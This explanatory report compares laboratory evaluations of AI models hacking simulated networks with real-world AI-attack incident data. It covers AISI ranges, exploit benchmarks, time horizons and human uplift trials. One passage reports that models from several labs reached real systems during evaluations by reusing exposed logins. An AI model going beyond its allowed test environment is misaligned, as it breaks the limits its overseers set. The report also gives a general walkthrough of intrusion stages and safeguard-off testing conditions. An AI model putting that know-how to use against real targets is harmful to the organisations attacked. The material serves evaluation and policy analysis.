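# Why laboratory tests and real-world incident data disagree about AI hacking

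## What the two kinds of evidence measure

AI hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to break into other people's computer systems. A person may carry out the attack using code or advice from an AI system, or the AI system may carry it out itself. Public evidence about AI hacking comes from researchers, who test AI systems on practice targets and record how far they get, and from companies and governments, which investigate real attacks and publish some of what they find. In 2026, these two kinds of evidence gave very different impressions of AI hacking.

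On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, working without human help, broke into a simulated, hardened company network in every completed run. Yet as of 17 November, the public ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed only 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected that the attacker used AI. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses involved was new, as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

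These facts can all be true at once. How much laboratory tests and incident data disagree depends on what an attack consists of and how it becomes known.

### The stages of an intrusion

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and objective. Suppose a criminal wants a ransom from a freight company with 300 staff.

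The criminal starts with reconnaissance, scanning the internet for firms that run a certain remote-login product and reading staff profiles to learn who handles the freight company's invoices. The next step is initial access. The criminal might exploit a flaw in the login product, send the invoice clerk a link to a fake sign-in page, or type in a password that leaked from somewhere else years ago. Simple methods like the last one matter a great deal. In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jiwon Lim noted that 82 percent of the intrusions that defenders detected in 2025 used no malicious software, and that many succeed through stolen or leaked logins.

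Once inside the clerk's laptop, the criminal sets up a way back in that survives a restart (the foothold). The criminal then steals a password that an IT technician typed while repairing the laptop last month, which is still in its memory (credential access). The technician can change settings that the clerk cannot, so the criminal now can too (privilege escalation), and can also log in to the file server, the payroll system and the backups (lateral movement). Finally, the criminal copies the customer database, deletes the backups, scrambles the servers and leaves a note demanding payment (the objective).

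Real intrusions are less orderly than this. An attacker may steal a dozen passwords and try a dozen machines before reaching anything of value.

A criminal can use AI at any of these points. If the criminal asks a chatbot to write the message to the clerk and does everything else by hand, this is an AI-assisted attack. In an AI-run attack, the criminal gives a target to software that connects a language model to hacking tools, and the model does some or all of the scanning, logging in and moving through the network. Such software is called an agentic offensive framework, and the NCSC's November warning was largely about these frameworks.

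### Known and unknown weaknesses

The flaw in the freight company's login product is a software vulnerability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a weakness in a program that someone can exploit to compromise a computer system's security. Most vulnerabilities that matter to ordinary companies are public knowledge. Someone has found the flaw, the maker has issued a fix (a patch), and a public catalogue has given the flaw a number, but some customers have not yet installed the patch. An attacker can target those customers without discovering a new flaw, but must act before they install the patch. According to CSIS, the first scans for vulnerable machines begin within minutes of a public announcement.

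A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists and even a careful customer is open to attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* bases its warning on AI systems that began finding zero-days in large numbers in the spring of 2026. Attackers also have many ways in that don't depend on a software flaw. The NCSC examples that Martin quoted were a forgotten key and an unprotected API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another.

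The distinction between finding new vulnerabilities and exploiting known ones affects how to read both kinds of evidence. A test that asks a model to exploit an already public vulnerability still requires real offensive work, as the security firm Irregular points out in *FrontierCyber*, but success may owe something to memory, and the test cannot show that the model would have found the flaw first. Nor does a surge in newly found vulnerabilities necessarily lead to a surge in attacks. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates by 22 September 2026, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, just after the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming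 months, warns cyber chief*, wrote that experts still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation. The marked rise that the NCSC announced three weeks later is compatible with this, because it was in attacks that used AI against familiar weaknesses, not in the exploitation that people expected to follow from so many new discoveries.

### Who attacks

AI adds different things for different attackers, depending on what they already know how to do. Novices have little skill and rely on other people's tools. CSIS found one service, Xanthorox AI, offering malicious code with instructions for as little as $300. But code of this kind often contains significant errors, which novices often cannot recognise.

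State agencies have specialists and patience, and they usually want information more than money. AI has mostly refined skills they already had. The Russian group Fancy Bear built a malware family, LAMEHUG, that sends ready-made prompts to an AI model during an operation. The security firm CrowdStrike judged that this did not make the malware meaningfully more effective or sophisticated.

Criminal groups fall between the two, and in the spring of 2026 CSIS expected attackers with moderate resources to gain the most from AI. Its examples include the ransomware gang Akira, which has hit more than 250 organisations, and North Korea, a state that steals for revenue. Attackers like these know enough to check what an AI system gives them, but they had lacked the staff to work quickly against many targets at once.

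Crime is also more visible than espionage. A victim of extortion learns of the attack from the ransom demand, while spies try to stay undetected. Incident data will therefore overrepresent crime, whatever the true balance is.

### A test score and its conditions

Here, a capability evaluation is a controlled test of how well an AI system can hack. The simplest form is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained puzzle that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a larger test that simulates a network of several machines, on which the model can try a whole multi-step attack. Results on the two can change at different rates. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and significant improvement on cyber ranges.

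Every test score depends on conditions the testers choose, including where the model starts, what counts as winning, who or what opposes it, how much computing it may use, and whether its safeguards (the refusals, filters and account bans by which a provider limits harmful use) are on. In Zero Energy, the models started with a machine that could already reach the network, and they won by recovering one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. The test did not include choosing a victim, stealing files or collecting a ransom. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further conditions: the testers had switched the safeguards off, the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to alarms, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI had intended.

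Test conditions can also lower a score. AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Bengio and colleagues write that cyber evaluations can overstate a model's ability if it saw the answers in training, or understate it if the testers fail to draw out all it can do.

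In a laboratory test, the testers know how many times the model tried and how many times it succeeded, so they can calculate a success rate. They can also repeat the test with one thing changed. Nobody knows how many attacks are attempted in the real world, because most failed attempts leave no public trace.

### How an attack becomes a data point

An attack enters an incident count only if someone notices it and someone publishes it. A count of AI attacks also requires AI attribution, which means establishing that the attacker used AI and what the AI contributed. This is separate from identifying the attacker.

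The freight company in the earlier example knows about the attack because of the ransom note. Its telemetry, the logs it keeps of activity on its own systems, shows a technician's account logging in to eleven machines at three in the morning. The company may not be able to tell from those logs whether a person or a language model chose the machines. A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic could tell if the attacker had used its service and it had looked at the right account. But an attacker can also download an open-weight model, which anybody can run on their own computers, and then no provider sees the activity. The company may also pay the ransom and not disclose the attack.

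The best evidence of AI use therefore tends to come from lucky finds. *AI Hacking Incidents* gives its top grade to cases where the provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was involved and has supporting evidence, such as recovered prompts or malicious software that calls a language model. Cases get lower grades if AI use is inferred from the style of the code or the evidence is thin. *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that it counts only what people noticed and wrote up. Bengio and colleagues are similarly cautious about trends in threat intelligence (reports by AI companies, security firms and governments on attackers and their methods), because a rise may come from AI, better detection or something unrelated.

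Tests occasionally become real incidents. Martin reported that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed logins. Such cases show that a model can reach a real system, but they don't measure how many criminals are using AI models.

### From attacks to reports

The route from an attack to a published report can be written as a product:

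reported AI attacks = attacks × share using AI × chance of discovery × chance that the AI use is recognised × chance of publication

Each factor after the first applies only to the attacks that remain after the previous step. For example, the chance of recognition is the chance that someone spots the use of AI in an attack that has already been discovered. Because the factors are defined this way, multiplying them does not assume that they are independent. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the factors combine.

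| Factor | Invented value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in a year | 100,000 | 100,000 attacks |
| Share using AI | 0.20 | 20,000 AI attacks |
| Chance of discovery | 0.30 | 6,000 that someone notices |
| Chance that the AI use is recognised | 0.05 | 300 that someone links to AI |
| Chance of publication | 0.10 | 30 reports |

In this invented example, 20,000 AI attacks produce 30 reports, or about one for every 667 attacks. Suppose investigators become three times as likely to recognise AI in the attacks they discover, with the chance rising from 0.05 to 0.15. They would then recognise it in 900 of the 6,000 discovered attacks, and reports would triple to 90 even though attackers had not changed their behaviour. Reports would also rise to 90 if the share of attacks using AI tripled from 0.20 to 0.60, so a reader who saw only the reports could not tell which change had happened.

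A single year's figure has the same problem. If only 2 percent of attacks use AI, and investigators recognise the AI in half of the AI attacks they discover, the result is again 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 30 reports, but from 2,000 AI attacks, a tenth as many as before.

The chain is a simplification. It counts only correct reports, whereas a ledger that also lists suspected cases will include some attacks in which AI played no part. It also ignores reporting delays: an attack in September may not be reported until December, so reports lag behind when attacks are rising fast. And each chance is an average over very different attacks, from ransomware, which is obvious to the victim, to espionage, which may stay hidden for years.

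Several explanations could account for the gap between the tests and the reports, and each concerns a particular part of the chain:

- Victims may never notice many of the attacks, which would make the chance of discovery low.
- Investigators may find an attack and miss the AI behind it, which would make the chance of recognition low (and if they find the AI but keep the case to themselves, it is the chance of publication that is low).
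- Attackers may be slow to take up AI, out of habit or because they cannot get the strongest models, which would keep down the share using AI.
- Tests may overstate what AI can do against real targets, in which case attackers have less reason to use it, and the share using AI is low for that reason.
- Something other than hacking skill may limit the damage, such as a shortage of people to negotiate ransoms and launder the proceeds, which would hold down the number of attacks and also the loss from each one, a quantity that the chain does not contain.

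The fourth of these had vocal supporters in 2026. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 11 June that year, addressed the sceptics' claim that Anthropic had exaggerated what its Mythos models could do.

If the tests and the incident counts disagree mainly because AI attacks go undiscovered or unrecognized, then the attacks are already happening and the counts miss them. If they disagree mainly because attackers are slow, the tests overstate what the models can do, or ransom negotiators are scarce, then most of the attacks that the tests suggest are possible have not happened. Several explanations can hold at once, and because the factors multiply, halving three of them cuts the number of reports to an eighth.

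A test score does not directly determine any of these factors. A model that solves a range in every run has a 100 percent success rate on that range, but that rate is not one of the factors in the chain. The model's skill affects them through how people use it. Greater skill may persuade more attackers to use AI, or let the same attackers take on more victims, but how many and how soon depend on the attackers. Even the chance of discovery is hard to infer from a score, though it seems to depend on hacking skill. When AISI described its ranges earlier in 2026, they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so a model that set off many alerts could score as well as one that set off none.

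## Tests of AI systems hacking on their own

A language model produces only text, so to test whether it can hack, testers connect it to a computer through a small program called a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a goal, and the model replies with a command, such as one that scans a machine for open connections. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next command. This loop repeats, without anyone picking targets or correcting mistakes, until the model reaches the goal or hits a limit. Testers usually set the limit in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

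The software that models use in these tests is fairly ordinary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scaffold from AISI's early tests on a simulated company network as a standard "ReAct" agent, in which the model alternates between reasoning in writing and issuing commands. The model had the tools of Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testing, and some additional hacking software. Tests differ much more in their targets and success criteria than in the software they provide.

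### Capture-the-flag tasks

Suppose the target is a small web shop on a single practice machine. The testers have put a secret string, the flag, in a file that only the shop's administrator can open, and they have built a flaw into the login page. The model tries a few odd usernames and learns from an error message that the page passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. It enters a fragment of database code as the username, and the database returns the administrator's password. The model then logs in, opens the file and submits the string. A script gives it one point if the string is correct and zero otherwise, so a model that gets the password and then runs out of tokens scores the same as one that never found the login page.

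A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so testers repeat each task and average the results. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels (technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert) and gives recent models five runs at each task. If a level had 20 tasks, a model would make 100 attempts, and 73 correct flags would give it a score of 73 percent.

AISI reported that score in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, on expert-level tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. According to gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent in a later set of AISI results, Mythos Preview 68.6 percent and the older GPT-5.4 52.4 percent. The two Mythos scores differ by more than the gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5 in the later set, so these results don't justify ranking either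 model above the other.

Earlier tests used puzzles that soon became too easy for AI models. Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from professional competitions, was released when models still found such puzzles hard. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the field, lists it as one of the few peer-reviewed hacking benchmarks, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The review also cites AISI figures showing that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from roughly 10 percent to 50 percent over two years.

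A high CTF score shows that a model has many of the separate skills an intruder needs, but not that it can use them in sequence on a network without being told which machine matters. RAND, a US research organisation, retested its own challenges with AI agents. Its report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reached a similar conclusion and called for tests with active defenders.

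### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Some benchmarks cover one skill in much more depth. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to make a program do what the attacker wants, and writing one can be far harder than showing that the vulnerability exists. For example, an overlong filename might crash a program. To exploit the crash, an attacker has to work out what the filename overwrites in memory, then choose a filename that makes the program run the attacker's commands.

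ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn an input that triggers a flaw into a working exploit. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary applications, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. As of July 2026, the best results were 157 tasks (about 17 percent) for Mythos Preview and 120 (about 13 percent) for GPT-5.5, according to Siddik. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. This is a large increase, but the scaffolds and budgets may have differed, so it may not be due to the models alone.

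GPT-6 Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, an easier benchmark. MindFort's *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity?* explains that the benchmark uses 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities across 13 Chrome releases, and that the model must get real copies of the browser to run code of its choosing. The model scored 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Older flaws have had more time to attract public write-ups, which the model may have seen in training, and the newer flaws may also be harder. The lower score is probably the better guide to how the model handles an unfamiliar flaw, and it is still high enough to worry browser makers. MindFort adds that the model found two zero-days during pre-release testing and combined them in one attack, so it can also exploit flaws that nobody else has described.

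How much the testers tell the model can change a result greatly. Siddik cites an older experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of a set of critical, publicly known vulnerabilities when it had the public description of each flaw, and 7 percent when it did not. ExploitGym also gives the model a large hint, an input that triggers the flaw, so its scores show how well a model can finish an exploit once somebody has found the flaw.

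### How a time horizon is calculated

A success rate depends on the mix of tasks in the test, so adding ten easy puzzles raises it. A time horizon is meant to be a measure that is meaningful outside the test. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit, uses this method for software engineering. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies it to a suite of self-contained hacking tasks, which test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

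AISI assigns each task a human completion time. For over a third of the tasks, it timed experts as they worked. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. AISI then runs the model on every task and records how often it succeeds. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so a smooth curve fitted to the results gives the task length at which the model's predicted success rate falls to 80 percent.

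In METR's method, the curve is a logistic one. One way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^c)

Here p is the chance the model succeeds, t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and c sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The following curve uses invented values of 40 minutes for h and 1.5 for c.

| Time an expert needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
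|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 97% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 40 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 16% |
| 8 hours | 2% |

The 80 percent horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8. The term (t / h)^c must then equal 0.25, so t is 40 × 0.25^(1/1.5), or about 16 minutes. This matches AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. AISI estimates that the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the model may use 2.5 million tokens on each.

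The 16 minutes is the expert's time, and the model may take much more or much less. The horizon also depends heavily on the reliability threshold. In the invented example, the same model has a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 percent reliability and 40 minutes at 50 percent, so a reader who compares one laboratory's 80 percent figure with another's 50 percent figure could mistake a difference in method for a difference in skill. Human time is also a rough measure of difficulty, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

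AISI is mainly interested in how fast the horizon grows. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. A horizon of 16 minutes grows to 45 minutes after a year if it doubles every 8 months (16 × 2^(12/8)), and to about 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months.

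The trend depends on few models, so AISI recalculated it with each one left out. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an independent study from 2025, found a similar doubling time of about five months. It combined five datasets, from terminal commands that take a person less than a minute to CTF tasks that take many hours. The short tasks were needed to place older models on the curve, because those models can do little else. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's figures for software tasks. These estimates share a method and may share its faults, but an odd choice of hacking puzzles is unlikely to have produced the trend.

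Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but AISI could no longer measure by how much. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. To estimate an 80 percent horizon, testers need some tasks on which the model often fails. If a model still succeeds nearly every time at 12 hours, testers can't tell from its scores whether its true horizon is 15 hours or 15 days.

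AISI deliberately sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, partly so that new models face the same conditions as old ones. The limit also keeps the method usable for a little longer, because without it models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. However, it makes the published horizons understate what the best models can do, since an attacker with money can buy as many tokens as the attack needs. More long tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare because somebody has to pay experts to spend a day or more on each. AISI has only a few human timings for the six long tasks it already uses.

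### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In a cyber range, the model has to work out for itself how to get from one machine to the next. The Last Ones, AISI's first company range, simulates a small, weakly defended corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer an unfamiliar program. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

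The designers planted a vulnerable route for the model to find, so they know what the attack involves and can divide it into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. A model that steals a technician's password but never finds the next server still gets credit for the password and everything before it. AISI reports the average number of steps each model completes and how many runs reach the end.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to reach the end of the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs took 32 steps each, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, which means the model usually failed well into the attack. GPT-5.5 reached the end in 2 of 10 runs in its first reported test and 3 of 10 in a later one. A later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview did so in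 6 of 10.

With only ten runs, luck alone could explain much of the difference between the two Mythos results. A model that succeeded 45 percent of the time would get three or fewer successes in ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The two GPT-5.5 results are even closer together. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, the second range, which is better evidence that it had improved.

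In a long attack, a small improvement at each step can also greatly raise the chance of finishing. Suppose a model must pass 32 steps in a row and has a 96 percent chance at each. It reaches the end 27 percent of the time (0.96^32). At 98 percent per step, it reaches the end 52 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 72 percent. In real runs, a failed step doesn't always end the attempt, because a model can often go back and try something else. But the calculation helps explain how success on a range can jump when scores on single tasks have risen only a little.

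Results also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, 40 times the limit in its time-horizon tests, and models were still making progress when they reached 100 million. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the AISI paper on both ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose "log-linearly" with computing, with no plateau. This means each multiplication of the budget by the same factor adds about the same amount. If going from 1 million tokens to 10 million gained a model four steps (an invented figure), going from 10 million to 100 million would gain it about four more. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed at 300 million, but larger budgets make testing more expensive.

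Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so the failure gave little evidence about whether the model could attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

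The consultancy Booz Allen has also tested AI models on industrial systems in its isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported in October that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one, they went from a compromised machine at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. This evidence is minor and comes from a firm that advises clients on security, but it is consistent with the Cooling Tower result.

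By April, AISI had concluded that ranges without defences, such as these two, would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish the best models from each other, and it began building harder ones.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of these, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The designers followed many of the practices of a careful company, including threat modelling, which means listing who might attack and how, then trying to block each route.

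The largest change from The Last Ones is that nobody planted a way into Zero Energy. Because the designers of the older range had planted one, a model that found a weakness there could guess that it led somewhere. On Zero Energy, a model might follow a promising lead for hours and find that it went nowhere. The testers could not know beforehand whether a route existed, and AISI expected the range to stay difficult for some time.

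It published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the one in most headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its median time and cost, which better reflect a typical run, were about three times as high. Both Astra models cost between $10 and $11 per hour at the median, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper almost entirely because it finished sooner.

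Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that a model never fails. A model that succeeded 80 percent of the time would still succeed in all twelve about 7 percent of the time. Even so, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck. OpenAI released Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

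How the Astra models got in may matter more than how long they took. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses about where the network might be weak, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones did not work. AISI had not seen models do this on its ranges before. One would expect this behavior on a range without a planted route, since a model that only repeated familiar techniques would have had little to use them on.

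OpenAI places a model in its highest category of cyber risk, "Critical", if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack, from start to finish, against hardened targets when told only the general goal. AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's rating of the Astra models as Critical. The Zero Energy results are evidence for the second condition, because a test on one simulated network cannot show what a model would do to many real ones.

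Between 10 and 13 November, AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The public gets a more restricted version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI offers approved security professionals a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 but still monitors their use.

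Nobody was responding to alarms, and internet access was off throughout. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. The models had much less to search, but the lack of users made some things harder because there were no employees to trick or careless habits to exploit.

The models had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the configuration mistake effectively started them from "assumed compromise", as though an intruder were already inside. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower gave models access to the network by design. All three ranges therefore tested the stage after the freight company's criminal has a way into the network. None tested whether a model could get in from the outside, so evidence on that has to come from elsewhere, such as the exploit benchmarks.

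These conditions make it unclear how far the result applies to real companies. They matter less for comparing the three models, which all faced the same network. Comparing results between ranges is harder because AISI says that Zero Energy is significantly more difficult than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference. Nobody can therefore calculate a rate of progress from Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 in April to GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 in 12 in November. The results also cannot be used to rank laboratories, because AISI has so far tested only OpenAI models on the new range.

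The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and reached a less dramatic conclusion about well-defended systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 percent both on individual network-attack challenges and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But none of Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's findings, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and the two organisations attacked different targets. Readers need to know what the defences were before drawing conclusions from the word.

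Irregular's challenges also tested evasion, which AISI's ranges did not score. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52 percent on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51 percent, even though Astra solved Zero Energy every time it finished and Sol never solved it. If that pattern holds elsewhere, newer models may be getting much better at breaking into networks without getting much better at avoiding detection.

AISI plans to test models from other laboratories on Zero Energy. It also plans a new version of the range with two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, so it can measure how often a model gets in separately from how far it goes afterwards.

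## Experiments with people who are given AI

Autonomous tests measure what a model can do without human help. Attackers can also use AI to help with attacks they run themselves, and a model's score in an autonomous test is a poor guide to how much it helps them. A model may write a working exploit for someone who doesn't know how to run it, or add nothing for an expert who could have written the same exploit. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than comparable people do without it.

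### How an uplift trial works

Suppose 100 volunteers agree to attack a practice network. The researchers randomly assign 50 to use AI and 50 to use only a search engine. If 20 people in the AI group complete the attack (40 percent) and 12 in the search-engine group do (24 percent), the measured uplift is 16 percentage points. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more motivated or skilled than those who don't, and the researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of the AI.

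Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) used a simpler design. Its 62 volunteers, half of them experts in offensive security, spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with both a search engine and the model Llama 3 405B. The study needed fewer people because it compared each volunteer's results with and without the model. But volunteers may have done better in the second hour because they had warmed up, or worse because they were tired, and one set of challenges may have been harder than the other.

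Random assignment removes those problems but leaves others. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Criminals do not volunteer, so the studies use students and professionals, whose motives differ. Volunteers know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try. Those in the control group can also cheat by using a chatbot on their phones, which makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the measured uplift. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model began refusing more requests after an unannounced update. In a three-month study, early and late participants might effectively use different models.

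People's skill with AI also changes over time. An interviewee at an AI company expected complete beginners to gain little from AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. An uplift trial measures how well people use AI at the time of the trial, while a government deciding whether to worry about a model may want to know how well people will use it in two years.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

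AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial with people below expert level, and Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) reported the results on 28 May in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and people with a technical background attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of the participants had AI tools. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

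The main measure was whether participants completed three attack chains, each a full attack from start to finish. The AI group mostly did not do better by a statistically significant margin, meaning one too large to be explained by chance differences between the groups. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

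AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going but did not make every later step easier. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. The speed figures are hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slower novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would make the speedup from AI look smaller than it was.

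Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. An attacker with an unrestricted model would lose less time to refusals, so the trial may understate how much AI could help them.

### What a non-significant result can rule out

It is tempting to read "not significant" as "AI did not help", but a trial of this size could easily miss a useful amount of help. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a difference between two completion rates is:

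margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 78 people in each group and about half of them finishing, the margin is roughly 16 points. If 54 percent finished with AI and 46 percent without it (invented figures), the measured uplift would be 8 points, with a plausible range from −8 to 24. This result would not be statistically significant, because the range includes zero, but it would still be compatible with AI helping a lot.

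A trial like this was likely to produce a significant result only if AI made a large difference. It would do so about a quarter of the time if the true uplift were 10 points, and 80 percent of the time if the true uplift were about 22 points.

The novice figure is less certain because it comes from fewer people. Assuming half of the participants were novices, the margin of error for novices alone would be about 22 points, so the true uplift behind the measured 18 points could be anywhere from −4 to 40. The 13-point difference between novices and technical participants would have a margin of about 31 points. These margins are smaller if very few or nearly all participants finish, but the trial is still weak evidence that novices gain more than others.

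The results on the harder chains were clearer, and they are good evidence that people below expert level would rarely have completed these attacks with the chatbots of 2025. If none of 78 people with AI had finished a chain, the true completion rate for people like them would very probably be below 4 percent. A few people may have finished, which would raise that limit somewhat.

Small uplifts can matter when there are many attackers. If AI raised the completion rate from 10 to 15 percent, the trial would probably not detect the change, but the same number of attackers would succeed 50 percent more often.

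### The same challenges with agents

RAND later gave the challenges to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, while the participants in the trial had been given eight hours. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and intervened only when processes froze.

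The trial ended in January 2026, and the retest reflects what was publicly available in April. By the time the trial's results came out in late May, they no longer described what a novice could do with a current tool. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had warned about this problem: researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model, but to repeat an uplift trial they must recruit new people.

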